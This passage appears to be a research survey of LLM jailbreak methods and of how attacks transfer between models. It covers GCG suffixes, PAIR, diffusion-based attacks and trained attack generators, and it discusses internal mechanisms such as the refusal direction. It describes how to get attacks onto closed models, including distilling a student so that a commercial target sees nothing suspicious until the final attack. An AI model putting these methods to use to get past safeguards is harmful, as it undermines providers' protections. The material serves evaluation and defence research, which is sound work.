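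A full grid guarantees variety only across the categories chosen in advance. It has no cell for a weakness outside the ten styles, and two styles may exploit the same weakness. Prompts may also be mislabeled, because the method chooses the cell before writing the prompt and doesn't check that the prompt belongs there. For example, if the model is told to use misspellings but doesn't, the prompt still goes in the misspelling column.

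In each cell of a grid of categories and styles, *RainbowPlus* (2025) keeps every prompt that is harmful enough and different enough in wording, instead of only the best one. This produces far more prompts, which is useful for training data. But the number of categories and styles stays the same, so a larger archive isn't evidence of more weaknesses.

### Jailbreaks that people wrote

Jailbreaks written by people provide an outside check on all of these methods. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had posted over one year on Reddit, Discord and websites and in open datasets. They grouped the prompts by edit distance into 131 communities of similar texts. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, searched logs of real conversations with chatbots. They had a language model describe the tactics in each attempt,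 then sorted the descriptions into about 5,700 clusters.

That is far more than Samvelyan and colleagues' ten styles or Tava's seven families, but the counts depend on how narrowly one defines a tactic. "Pretend to be a character" could be one tactic or several hundred. The attack results are more telling than the counts. Jiang and colleagues combined the mined tactics into new prompts and report up to 4.6 times as many diverse, successful attacks as existing automated methods, which suggests that those methods were missing tactics that ordinary users had found.

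Playing a character is among the best-known human strategies, but in Tava's experiment it accounted for at most 9.3% of successes in any update, and claims of authority accounted for at most 2.8%. These low shares would indicate a gap in the generator only if it didn't try these strategies. It may instead have tried them and failed because Phi-4-mini resists them, since developers have had years to train models against famous prompts.

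A more basic limit of the diffusion attacks is that their prompts are 32 or 64 tokens long, while many of the prompts people share run to hundreds of words, with a backstory and a list of rules. People can also work towards a harmful answer over several messages, and all the generators described here use single messages. Short generated prompts therefore miss some of what people do, and how much of the rest they cover is unknown, because neither diffusion study compares its prompts with a corpus of jailbreaks that people wrote. An evaluator could have people label the tactics in both sets without knowing which set each prompt came from, and then report the share of human tactics that also appear among the successful generated prompts.

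Even a perfect score on that test would not account for attacks missing from the corpus. A collection of public posts favours prompts that their authors were proud to share and omits those that people kept private so they would keep working. Chat logs include private attempts and failures, but a million conversations are too many to read, so researchers depend on automated filters to find the attacks. These filters will tend to miss attacks that look like ordinary requests and draw harmful answers in ordinary language, which may be the kind that matters most.

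Running two different filters on the same logs gives a rough estimate of how many attack attempts both miss. Suppose one filter finds 200 attempts, the other finds 150, and 100 appear in both lists. If the filters miss attempts independently, the total is about 200 × 150 / 100 = 300. Together they found 250, so they missed about 50. But an inconspicuous attack is hard for both filters to spot, so the true number missed is probably higher.

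## Transfer experiments: what carries over from one model to another

A varied set of prompts is more likely to contain one that works on a model nobody has attacked yet. This matters because evaluators often search for prompts on an open model, which they can query as much as they like, and then try them on a commercial one, where the prompts are useful only if they transfer.

### Four kinds of transfer

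Papers use the word for at least four different things:

- An evaluator finds a prompt on one model and sends the same text to another. Most of the early results, including those for GCG's suffixes, are of this kind.
- An evaluator trains a generator against one model and has it write new prompts for another.
- An evaluator trains a generator on some behaviours and uses it on others, with the same target throughout.
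- An evaluator sends one set of prompts to several models, none of which had any part in producing them. The diffusion attack and Best-of-N work this way, so there is no source model to transfer from.

An attack can transfer well to new behaviours but badly to other models. The suffix that Zou and colleagues optimised for Llama 2 worked on 84% of new behaviours, but a later study found that suffixes for the smaller Llama 2 chat model did not work on the larger one.

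### What to compare a transfer rate with

Suppose that an evaluator tries 100 prompts on models A and B. On A, 40 succeed, and 20 of those 40 also succeed on B. A transfer rate of 50% sounds impressive, but its meaning depends on how the other 60 prompts do on B:

| | Succeed on B | Fail on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed on A | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Fail on A | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| All prompts | 45 | 55 | 100 |

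Here 45% of all the prompts succeed on B: 50% of those that succeeded on A and 42% of those that failed on A. Success on A therefore barely predicts success on B, and with so few prompts the difference between 50% and 42% could easily be chance. If only 2 of the 60 prompts that failed on A had succeeded on B, the transfer rate would still be 50%, but only 3% of the prompts that failed on A would have succeeded on B. That difference would be strong evidence that the two models share weaknesses.

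Testing prompts on A also reduces the number of queries to B. An evaluator who sends B only the prompts that worked on A needs two prompts per success, compared with 2.2 in the first case and 4.5 in the second without testing on A.

Transfer can look stronger than it is when some behaviours are easier to elicit than others. Suppose that 50 of 100 prompts concern easy behaviours and succeed 80% of the time on each of models A and B, independently, while the other 50 concern hard behaviours and never succeed. Then 40 prompts succeed on A, and 80% of those also succeed on B, compared with 13% of the prompts that fail on A. Yet among the prompts for easy behaviours, those that succeed on A are no more likely to succeed on B than those that fail on A. Evaluators should therefore compare prompts for the same behaviour.

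A further baseline is the plain request, because some models answer harmful requests without any attack. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, found that Koala 7B, an open chat model, gave harmful answers to 32% of plain AdvBench requests. An attack with an ASR of 40% on Koala would have added only eight points. They therefore report

ΔASR = ASR with the suffix − ASR without it,

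and set negative values to zero.

### Gradient suffixes: the first claims and a re-test

Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chat models, and tried them on commercial models with 388 new behaviours:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 0% | 31.7% |
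| One suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The well-known high figures are in the last row, which counts a behaviour as broken if any of four suffixes works. For PaLM 2, the researchers also checked eight answers to each prompt. A single suffix succeeded much less often, though still far more often than the plain request on every model except Claude 2. Transfer to the commercial models improved during the first half of the optimisation and then declined, which suggests the suffix was becoming too specific to the open models.

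Meade and colleagues repeated the experiment on 13 open models. They used the same three combinations of source models as Zou and colleagues, and optimised three suffixes for each. They tested the suffixes on the same 25 requests used in the optimisation, so any failure had to come from the change of model.

The suffixes transferred to some models, such as MPT 7B and Guanaco 7B, but not to others, such as OpenChat 3.5. They did worst on the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, the ones whose developers had used preference training for safety. The average ΔASR was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling.

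Meade and colleagues then optimised suffixes directly on the preference-trained models. These did not transfer consistently either, even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, partly because many of them barely worked on the model they were optimised on. On Llama 2 13B, the average ΔASR was 4%. Two of the three suffixes optimised on both Llama 2 models together failed on every request. A suffix that doesn't work on its source model is a poor test of transfer, so this second experiment mainly shows that GCG is unreliable on preference-trained models.

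The measured success rates may be somewhat too low, because Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard as the judge, and it missed 47% of jailbreaks in the comparison of judges for PAIR. But missing half of the successes would not reduce a high success rate to zero. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they found little transfer to GPT-4. They conclude that GCG doesn't reliably find suffixes that work on most other models, but they don't claim that no such suffixes exist.

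SALSA's imitation GCG suffixes jailbroke Llama 2 13B on nearly every request, even though SALSA's training data included no suffixes from that model. But that result allowed 100 attempts per request, and a single suffix rarely worked. Any claim about transfer therefore needs to state how many prompts the evaluator sent per request.

### Why gradient search misses transferable prompts

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, argue that GCG's loss function makes it less likely to find transferable prompts. Many prompts could get a harmful answer from a given model, and some of those would also work on other models. But GCG searches only for prompts that make the source model begin its answer with one exact phrase, which excludes many of the transferable ones.

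The loss is stricter than it needs to be in two ways. First, it requires the model to open its answer with wording it might never otherwise use. In the bookshop example, the search would reject a suffix that made the chatbot reveal the ending in its own words, because the loss rewards only the evaluator's sentence. Second, it requires every token of the opening to match, including punctuation and layout near the end, which vary between models. Optimising for these details fits the suffix to one model's formatting.

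Yang and colleagues remove the first demand by stating the desired opening in the prompt itself, and the second by computing the loss on only the start of the opening. They optimised prompts on Llama 3 8B with 20 HarmBench questions and tested them on 200, repeating each experiment three times:

| Model | GCG | Modified method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B (source) | 31.5% | 85.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 17.8% | 88.2% |
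| Qwen2 7B | 31.5% | 87.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 72.2% |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 24.0% | 58.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-4 | 5.8% | 13.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 0.3% | 10.7% |
| Average, excluding the source | 18.4% | 50.3% |

The prompts transferred well to models with weaker defences than the source and poorly to models with similar or stronger ones. The average of 50.3% therefore depends heavily on which targets the researchers chose, and would be much lower if all of them were models like Gemma and GPT-4.

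Much of the gain could come from prompts being more effective overall rather than more transferable. With ordinary GCG, the average attack success rate (ASR) on the other models was 58% of the ASR on the source model. With the modified method it was 59%, so success on the other models grew roughly in proportion to success on the source. When Llama 2 was the source, however, the ratio rose from 40% to 64%.

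Yang and colleagues provided better evidence for the explanation by varying how much of the opening counted towards the loss. When they included all of it instead of only the start, the ASR on the source model fell modestly, from 85.2% to 71.8%, but transfer to Llama 2, a more robust model, almost disappeared, with the ASR falling from 21% to 2.5%. The change made no difference on Qwen2, which has weaker defences.

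Stating the opening in the prompt accounts for most of the average gain. With that change alone, the average on the other models was 44.8%, while shortening the loss alone gave 14.1%, slightly worse than ordinary GCG. The main results don't include a control that states the opening without any optimised text. Zou and colleagues had tried something similar, which raised the success rate from 1.8% to 5.7% on GPT-3.5 and from 8.0% to 13.1% on GPT-4. If that is a fair guide, the optimised text was essential on GPT-3.5 but may have added very little on GPT-4.

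ASR also depends heavily on the choice of requests. The same prompts had an ASR of 13.5% on GPT-4 with HarmBench, 15.4% with a set of questions from real attacks and 59.4% with AIR-Bench, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. Ordinary GCG also did much better on GPT-4 with AIR-Bench, at 28.1%, so GPT-4 may answer many of those requests without any attack. A ΔASR would show how much of the 59.4% was due to the prompts.

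### PAIR's prompts against GCG's

PAIR's readable prompts seem to transfer better than GCG's suffixes. Chao, Robey and colleagues took the prompts that had succeeded on one model and sent them to others. The table gives the share that worked, with the corresponding number of behaviours in brackets:

| Prompts | Number sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, from Vicuna | 88 | 52% (46) | 27% (24) | 25% (22) | 1% (1) |
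| GCG, from Vicuna | 56 | 57% (32) | 4% (2) | 4% (2) | 0% (0) |
| PAIR, from GPT-4 | 48 | 65% (31) | – | 44% (21) | 2% (1) |

On GPT-3.5, GCG had a higher transfer rate than PAIR, but PAIR broke more behaviours because it started with more successful prompts. On GPT-4 and Gemini, PAIR did far better on both measures. Each method's prompts worked on Llama 2 at most once.

Whether an evaluator should reuse old prompts depends on how much more a new search would find. When PAIR was run directly on GPT-3.5, with up to 90 attempts per behaviour, it found jailbreaks for 51 of the 100 behaviours. The prompts from Vicuna worked for 46, with at most one attempt each, so a new search would have gained little. The gap was larger on GPT-4 and Gemini, where direct attacks succeeded for 48 and 73 behaviours, compared with 24 and 22 for the prompts from Vicuna.

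Only successful prompts were tested on the other models, so the results can't show whether success on Vicuna predicted success on those models. PAIR's failed prompts might have done nearly as well on GPT-3.5.

### When a transferred attack beats a direct one

In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, Lüdke and colleagues ran four attacks directly on each target, then ran them on Llama 3 8B and used the resulting prompts on the other targets. One of the four, PGD, is a gradient attack that optimises a continuous version of the prompt and converts the result back into tokens.

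| Attack | On Llama 3 8B (source) | Phi 4 Mini, direct | Phi 4 Mini, transferred | Qwen 2.5 7B, direct | Qwen 2.5 7B, transferred | LAT, direct | LAT, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 70% | 97% | 29% | 96% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| PGD | 13% | 40% | 23% | 68% | 51% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoDAN | 59% | 12% | 0% | 97% | 97% | 2% | 0% |
| PAIR | 25% | 33% | 41% | 57% | 66% | 14% | 12% |

(On Circuit Breakers and MixAT, all four attacks were at 8% or below either way.)

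GCG's ASR on Phi 4 Mini fell from 97% in the direct attack to 29% under transfer, so most of its direct success depended on optimising against that model. PAIR's ASR rose from 33% to 41%, but chance could explain the rise. With 100 behaviours, two independent runs of the same attack would differ by eight points or more about a quarter of the time. It would also be surprising if prompts written in response to Llama 3's refusals worked better on Phi than prompts written in response to Phi's own.

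The rise on Phi and a similar one on Qwen suggest that PAIR, with only 20 attempts per behaviour here, gained little from the target's feedback. An attack that hardly adapts to its target loses little when the target changes. A small drop from direct to transferred ASR can mean that the prompts exploit a weakness the models share, or just that the attack never adapted to the source. Transferred ASR can also exceed direct ASR.

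PAIR's prompts, written against Llama 3, broke 25 behaviours on that model and 66 on Qwen. At least 41 of those 66, a majority, were therefore behaviours that PAIR had failed to break on Llama 3. AutoDAN and PGD also each broke at least 38 behaviours on Qwen that they had not broken on Llama 3. "Transfer" is a misleading word for these results, because they reflect Qwen refusing less than Llama 3 more than successes carrying over.

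For an evaluator choosing prompts for a new target, the attack success rate (ASR) on that target matters more than how far it dropped in transfer. GCG's ASR fell 24 points on Qwen while PAIR's rose nine, but GCG's was still higher, at 72% to PAIR's 66%. GCG had also used far more computation.

### One set of prompts for every target

Lüdke and colleagues' own attack has the same figures in both comparisons because they sent the same 2,000 prompts per behaviour to all six models. The attack succeeded on most behaviours against every model. This helps an evaluator testing many models, who has to generate the prompts only once.

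The same prompts did not necessarily work on all six models. For example, for some behaviour, ten of the 2,000 prompts might succeed on LAT and ten different ones on Circuit Breakers. The behaviour would count as broken on both models, although no prompt worked on both. To test whether the models share weaknesses, one would count the prompts that succeed on both and compare that count with the number expected by chance. With ten successes on each model, chance alone would give 10 × 10 / 2,000 = 0.05 shared prompts on average, so even two or three would be notable. The ASRs don't show how many prompts were shared, but the experiment would have produced the data to count them, because every prompt went to every model.

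### Trained generators on new targets

A trained generator can write new prompts for a new target, so it doesn't depend on any particular prompt transferring. In the comparison at 512 attempts in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, two generators came to the targets already trained on other models. AmpleGCG had learned to imitate GCG's suffixes, and Jailbreak-R1 had learned to write readable prompts. These are their results on the 60 training behaviours, with GCG run directly on each target for comparison:

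| Target | AmpleGCG | Jailbreak-R1 | GCG, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 8% | 85% | 68% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23% | 92% | 85% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 72% | 53% |
| Circuit Breakers | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| LAT | 0% | 22% | 10% |
| CAT | 0% | 42% | 2% |

GCG's suffixes worked well on the ordinary models when it searched on those models, but AmpleGCG's imitations of suffixes found on other models mostly failed. Meade and colleagues likewise found that individual suffixes transfer poorly, and generating hundreds of new ones didn't solve that problem. Jailbreak-R1 did better than GCG on every target model without adapting to any of them. AmpleGCG and Jailbreak-R1 differ in training method, underlying model and the kind of prompt they write, so readability may not be the only reason Jailbreak-R1's prompts transferred better.

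The IHO paper tested transfer more systematically. It tried the generator trained for each target on every target, including with the 40 held-out behaviours. The generators usually did best on the model they were trained on. They also did well on other models of similar robustness, so a generator trained on one hardened model tended to work on another.

Transfer was poor in both directions when the source and target models differed greatly in robustness. Generators trained on weakly defended models were ineffective against robust ones, as one would expect, but generators trained on robust models also lost effectiveness on weaker ones. The researchers suggest that these generators had learned to get round defences that the weaker models don't have. By contrast, Yang and colleagues found that prompts from a robust source did very well on weaker targets.

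The similar models may share more than robustness. Circuit Breakers and LAT are both modified versions of Llama 3 8B, so a generator trained on one could work against the other because of traits both inherited from that base model. CAT is a better test of whether robustness itself matters, since it comes from Llama 2.

The judge also stays the same when the target changes. If a generator has learned to elicit answers that StrongREJECT overrates, it may elicit them from a new target too, and the inflated scores would look like transfer.

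These results are hard to apply because the best source is a model about as robust as the target, and the target's robustness is what the evaluator wants to measure. One solution is to train generators on several open models, ranging from weak to strong robustness, and test each generator against the target on a few behaviours. The evaluator can then use the most successful generator for the remaining behaviours. The final ASR should exclude the pilot behaviours, because the generator was chosen for its high success rate on them and including them would bias the result upward.

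### Results on closed models

Lüdke and colleagues sent prompts from four attacks to GPT-5, with 100 attempts per behaviour and the model's reasoning set to the minimum. The attack success rate was 53% for the diffusion attack, 13% for Best-of-N, 4% for GCG and 1% for PGD. The GCG and PGD prompts came from attacks on Llama 3 8B, while the other two methods used no source model. Best-of-N had matched the diffusion attack on the ordinary open models, so testing on GPT-5 revealed a difference between the two methods that those models had not.

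The 53% ASR depends entirely on StrongREJECT's scores at a threshold of 0.5. If the judge mislabelled 0.5% of harmless answers as harmful, false positives alone would give an ASR of about 39% after 100 attempts. The low ASRs for GCG and PGD don't rule this out, because their failures were probably mostly plain refusals, which are easier to judge than answers to prompts that have drifted from the request. The ranking of the four attacks is more reliable than the 53% figure.

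The test used the August 2025 version of GPT-5. It doesn't show how the model would have done with more reasoning, or how later OpenAI models would do.

The IHO researchers also attacked the other commercial target, GLM-5.3-Flash, with a generator trained only on Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model. With 128 attempts per behaviour, the Qwen-trained generator had an ASR of 92.5%, compared with 85% for the generator trained on GLM itself. The published rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which fits a test on the 40 held-out behaviours. If so, the two generators succeeded on 37 and 34 behaviours, a difference well within chance. The researchers suggest that Qwen may have been the better model to train on because it gives harmful answers more readily, so the generator had more successes to learn from early on.

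Even if the two generators are equally good, the one from Qwen has a considerable advantage. Its many thousands of training attempts were all on a model the researchers could run themselves, so GLM's provider would have seen only the 5,120 attempts in the test.

Both GLM figures use StrongREJECT at the stricter threshold of 0.8. IHO's success rate on GLM remained high after the researchers corrected it with human labels. But their audit appears to have used GLM's answers to prompts from the generator trained on GLM, so it doesn't directly confirm the 92.5% for the generator transferred from Qwen.

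### Limits on testing closed models

Meade and colleagues left commercial models out of most of their analysis because a provider may already have patched a model against known suffixes, and because outsiders don't know which filters or hidden instructions the provider adds. If an attack worked on GPT-4 one year and failed the next, the model, the filters or the hidden instructions might have changed. A failed transfer to a closed model is therefore weak evidence about the model, though it may still be good evidence about the whole product, including its filters and instructions.

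Providers can also stop the tests, as OpenAI did when it suspended the IHO researchers' account. For similar reasons, the researchers chose to test GLM instead of Anthropic's models. Lüdke and colleagues, who had credits from OpenAI's programme for researchers, completed their tests on GPT-5.

If evaluators avoid the providers most likely to suspend their accounts, fewer attacks on those providers' models will be published, and the models may look safer than they are. Suspension is also a defence that attack success rate at a fixed budget doesn't measure. A provider that closes an account after 50 suspicious requests makes an attack that needs 500 much less practical, even if it would eventually have succeeded. How much this protects the model depends on how easily an attacker can open another account, which a research group that has signed an access agreement can't properly test.

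Evaluators who do get access can make their results easier to interpret by recording the exact model version and date, sending the plain requests on the same day as a baseline, and counting requests that a filter blocks separately from those the model refuses. In the GLM experiment, the researchers treated blocked requests as empty answers, so the ASR doesn't show how much of the resistance came from the filter rather than the model.

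## Why prompts transfer: studies of model internals

A transfer experiment can show that a prompt works on two models, but not why. Researchers have offered three explanations, which have different consequences for defenders. For example, changing how one developer trains refusals may not help much if models share weaknesses because they learn from the same text, but it might help if the cause is that their refusals are too alike.

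### Three explanations

Lüdke and colleagues' lower bound on coverage relies on *shared data*, the overlap in models' training text. If this overlap is the main reason prompts transfer, two models trained on the same text should share clearly more jailbreaks than two trained on different text, all else being equal.

The *shared representations* explanation is that jailbreaks transfer because models have similar activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes as it reads a prompt. If two models both represent a harmful request framed as a study guide much like a harmless homework question, the same trick should work on both. Only this explanation predicts that making two models' activations more alike, without changing their training text or refusals, will make more jailbreaks transfer between them.

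The third possibility is *shared refusal mechanisms*. Developers use similar methods and examples in safety training, so their models may recognise harmful requests in similar ways and miss the same ones. In that case, two copies of one base model given different safety training should be vulnerable to different prompts.

All three explanations could be partly true. Training text shapes a model's representations, and safety training builds on those representations, so an experiment has to change one of them while holding the others fixed. This is hard, and most of the studies below do it only partly.

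### Similar representations and transfer

The main evidence about representations comes from Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 10,329 prompts ten times. The prompts combined 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests. A prompt's *strength* on the source model is the average StrongREJECT score of its ten answers, and it succeeds on the target model if its best score there is at least 0.5.

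To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues gave every model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the last token, about 80% of the way through the layers. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour pairs they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If the models agree on 60 of the 100 neighbours of every instruction, the similarity is 60 / 140, or 0.43. They chose the 80% depth because it predicted transfer best, which probably makes the relationship between similarity and transfer look somewhat stronger than it is.

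They then tested how well a prompt's strength on one model (the source) predicts its success on another (the target). They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a prompt that succeeds on the target is stronger on the source than one that fails. Guessing would give 0.5. Strength always predicted success well when the two models were very similar, but only sometimes when they were dissimilar. This relationship between similarity and prediction was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the models are that large, which makes 15 pairs.

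The correlation can't separate the three explanations, because models in the same family tend to have similar representations and also to share training text, a tokenizer and safety training.

A text prompt can transfer between models even when their activations differ. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) considers two networks that compute the same outputs from the same inputs through different internal representations. Any text that breaks one must also break the other. The paper also describes attacks that alter a language model's activations directly, which jailbroke the attacked model but failed to transfer. Similar activations therefore seem to matter most for attacks that act on activations.

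### What the distillation experiment isolates

Angell and colleagues also tested whether making models more similar increased transfer. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's answers. Each student trained on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, mixed with 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests to preserve its safety training. The teacher never received a harmful request.

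Each of the three pairs had a teacher and a student from different families. Similarity rose most when Gemma 2 27B taught Qwen 2.5 14B, from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in 100 to 59. In the other two pairs it rose by 0.10 to 0.12. After distillation, prompts that were strong on the student worked better on the teacher in all three pairs and at every strength threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. GCG suffixes optimised on the distilled students also transferred better than those optimised on the original students.

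This rules out one simple explanation, that the student used the teacher's harmful answers to learn which requests the teacher would accept. An attacker could also use the method against a commercial model without sending it anything suspicious until the final attack.

Distillation doesn't isolate the effect of similar representations, because it changes several things at once. The student learns from text that the teacher wrote, so the two models also share data. It also picks up the teacher's phrasing and way of opening an answer, which affect whether a jailbreak works. The timing doesn't fit perfectly either, since similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, but transfer didn't follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues attribute the mismatch to measuring similarity at a single layer.

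The set of prompts also changes, because the transfer score covers only those that are strong on the student. Training on thousands of refusals may make the student harder to break, and the prompts that still pass the threshold could be the ones that work on most models. Transfer would then rise even if the student had become no more like its teacher.

A crossed design would address most of this. An evaluator could distil one copy of the student from teacher A and another from teacher B, then test the same fixed set of prompts on both copies and both teachers. If similarity causes transfer, a prompt's success on each copy should best predict its success on that copy's own teacher. Shared phrasing and shared data would remain possible causes.

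### The refusal direction

Research on refusal mechanisms often uses the *refusal direction*, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. To find it, researchers record the activations at the last token of many harmful and many harmless prompts, at one layer, and take

v = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts.

Subtracting this vector from a model's activations makes the model refuse harmful requests less often, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones.

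Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used this direction to study GCG suffixes. They measured three properties:

- *Refusal connectivity* is the dot product of v with the activation a on the plain request. It is large when the request strongly activates refusal.
- *Suffix push* is how much that dot product falls when the suffix is added.
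- *Orthogonal shift* is how far the suffix moves the activation in directions at right angles to v.

This example uses two dimensions, though real activations have thousands. Suppose v = (2, 0), the plain request has the activation (3, 2), and the suffix changes it to (1.5, 4). The dot product with v falls from 6 to 3, so the push is 3. The second coordinate is at right angles to v and changes from 2 to 4, so the orthogonal shift is 2.

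Ball and colleagues generated 100 suffixes for each of the 100 JailbreakBench behaviours on each of four models. They tried every suffix on the 99 behaviours it was not made for, which gives 990,000 combinations per model, and fitted a logistic regression that allows for some requests being easier and some suffixes stronger than others. These are the coefficients per standard deviation, with the first three properties in a single regression and prompt similarity in a separate one:

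| | Qwen 2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Similarity of the two requests | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.62 | 0.27 |

(All are statistically significant except −0.18.)

A coefficient of 1.06 multiplies the odds of success by about 2.9, and one of 3.61 by about 37. If a suffix had a 1% chance of success, one more standard deviation of push would raise it to about 3% on Llama 3.2 and 27% on Llama 2. Orthogonal shift has a smaller effect, with no consistent sign.

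A suffix made for one request is not much more likely to work on a related request than on an unrelated one. Similarity between the original request and the new one explained less than 5% of the variance in transfer success on every model, and less than 1% when a separate embedding model measured the similarity.

The importance of suffix push is less surprising than it seems from the coefficients. The refusal direction measures how strongly a model is inclined to refuse, so a suffix that stops a refusal should reduce that inclination. The result describes what successful suffixes do inside a model, but it does not explain why a suffix that does this in one model should also do it in another.

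Nearly all of this evidence also concerns transfer between requests on the same model. Ball and colleagues tested transfer between one pair of models, with 9,900 combinations in each direction. From Llama 3.2 to Qwen, the coefficient for push was 1.34 and the pattern was similar to the one within Qwen. From Qwen to Llama 3.2, so few suffixes worked that no coefficient was significant. Finding that a suffix's push on one model predicts its push on another would directly support the refusal explanation.

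The researchers tried two interventions, and both had small effects. First, they had Vicuna rephrase each request ten times and compared the change in refusal connectivity with the change in ASR. The correlation was −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, so connectivity accounted for at most about 3% of the variation. They also changed GCG's loss to favour suffixes with a larger push, which raised the share of successful combinations on Llama 3.2 from 1.38% to 2.14%. Favouring orthogonal shift raised it from 1.45% to 2.65%, though this test had only 2,000 combinations. Both results come from the best of six settings, which overstates the gains, and the strongest settings did worse than ordinary GCG. The researchers did not test either intervention's effect on transfer to another model.

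### Unreadable suffixes and readable prompts

Findings about GCG suffixes may not carry over to the prompts that generators write. GCG adds a suffix to a request, so the request alone is a natural baseline for measuring push. A diffusion model or PAIR writes a new prompt, which has no obvious baseline. If that prompt has drifted to a milder request, it will also activate refusal less because it is less harmful, and it would look like a prompt with a strong push even though it had not bypassed the model's safeguards.

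Some evidence suggests that different types of jailbreak share a mechanism. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) compared a model's activations on plain requests and on jailbreak versions of them, and computed an average difference for each type of jailbreak. Adjusting the activations with the difference from one type helped prevent jailbreaks of other types. The types included GCG suffixes and readable strategies such as fictional settings. This shows an overlap between types within each model, but readable prompts could still transfer between models for other reasons.

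In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, the published version of their study, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) report that prompts asking the model to play a character transfer far more often than prompts written in a cipher. They take this as support for shared representations, because natural language would use what models have in common, while ciphers would depend on quirks of each model. A simpler explanation is that a cipher prompt only works on models that can read the cipher. Readable prompts don't require that skill, which may partly explain why PAIR's prompts transferred better than GCG's to GPT-4.

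### Predicting susceptibility from a model's answers

Most commercial models don't give outsiders their activations, but anyone can compare their answers. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, did this for 82 models from 24 providers. An embedding model turned each answer into a vector, and the distance between two models was the root-mean-square distance between their vectors for the same prompts. Helm and colleagues used these distances to give each model a position in an eight-dimensional space, then predicted a new model's ASR from the ASRs of models near it. (ASR here is the share of 2,622 prompts that succeed.)

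They tested the method on 79 of the models, repeatedly using 50 models to predict the other 29. One task was to identify the most susceptible quarter of models, scored by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0.25 for random guesses. With 50 prompts per new model, position alone scored 0.87. Combining position with the share of those 50 prompts that succeeded raised the score to 0.94. With ten prompts per model, the combination scored 0.84.

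Adding the geometry helps most when there are very few prompts. With five, it reduced the average error in predicting ASR by about 5 percentage points, compared with using only the share of the five that succeeded. With 50, it reduced the error by only 0.3 points.

Answers to harmless prompts predicted susceptibility about as well as answers to a typical category of harmful prompts. This agrees with the work on activations, where similarity on harmless instructions was related to transfer. But Helm and colleagues predict how often adversarial prompts succeed against a model, not which ones succeed, so two models could each be susceptible to 40% of prompts with none of those prompts in common.

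They also gave Gemma 3 4B 100 different system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's message). The attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80% across these prompts, so a model's susceptibility can change a great deal even when its weights and training data stay the same.

### Varying the training data

None of these studies tests the shared-data explanation, because none varies the training text while keeping everything else fixed. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started from 75 base models with a billion parameters each, three for each of 25 collections of training text. The three models for each collection differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They then made two safety-trained versions of each base model, using the same examples in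 a different order, for a total of 150 models.

Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For every pair of models, the study correlated the two models' non-refusal rates, correcting for sampling noise. The last column below covers the 10% of prompts that worked best on the first model and gives their success rate on the second as a fraction of their success rate on the first.

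| What the two models share | Correlation | Success of the best prompts on the second model |
|---|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 | 99% |
| The same training text, but different base models | 0.811 | 93% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 92% |

All of these pairs had the same safety data. Changing the base model while keeping the text lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the text as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 collections.

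Chang and colleagues trained one base model twice more with the original seed and got different models, even though the text, its order and the initial weights were identical. Only the hardware, the software and tiny variations in processor arithmetic could differ. The two new models had an average correlation of 0.844 with each other and with the original, much closer to 0.811 than to 0.984.

This is evidence against a strong version of the shared-data explanation, in which the training text determines which prompts work, but it is weaker evidence against a weaker version. Models with different training text still had a correlation of 0.779, and the 25 collections may contain much the same kinds of text even though they differ in source and filtering. This overlap could account for much of the agreement. So could the safety data, which all 150 models shared, or the fact that almost any model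 complies more readily with some requests than with others.

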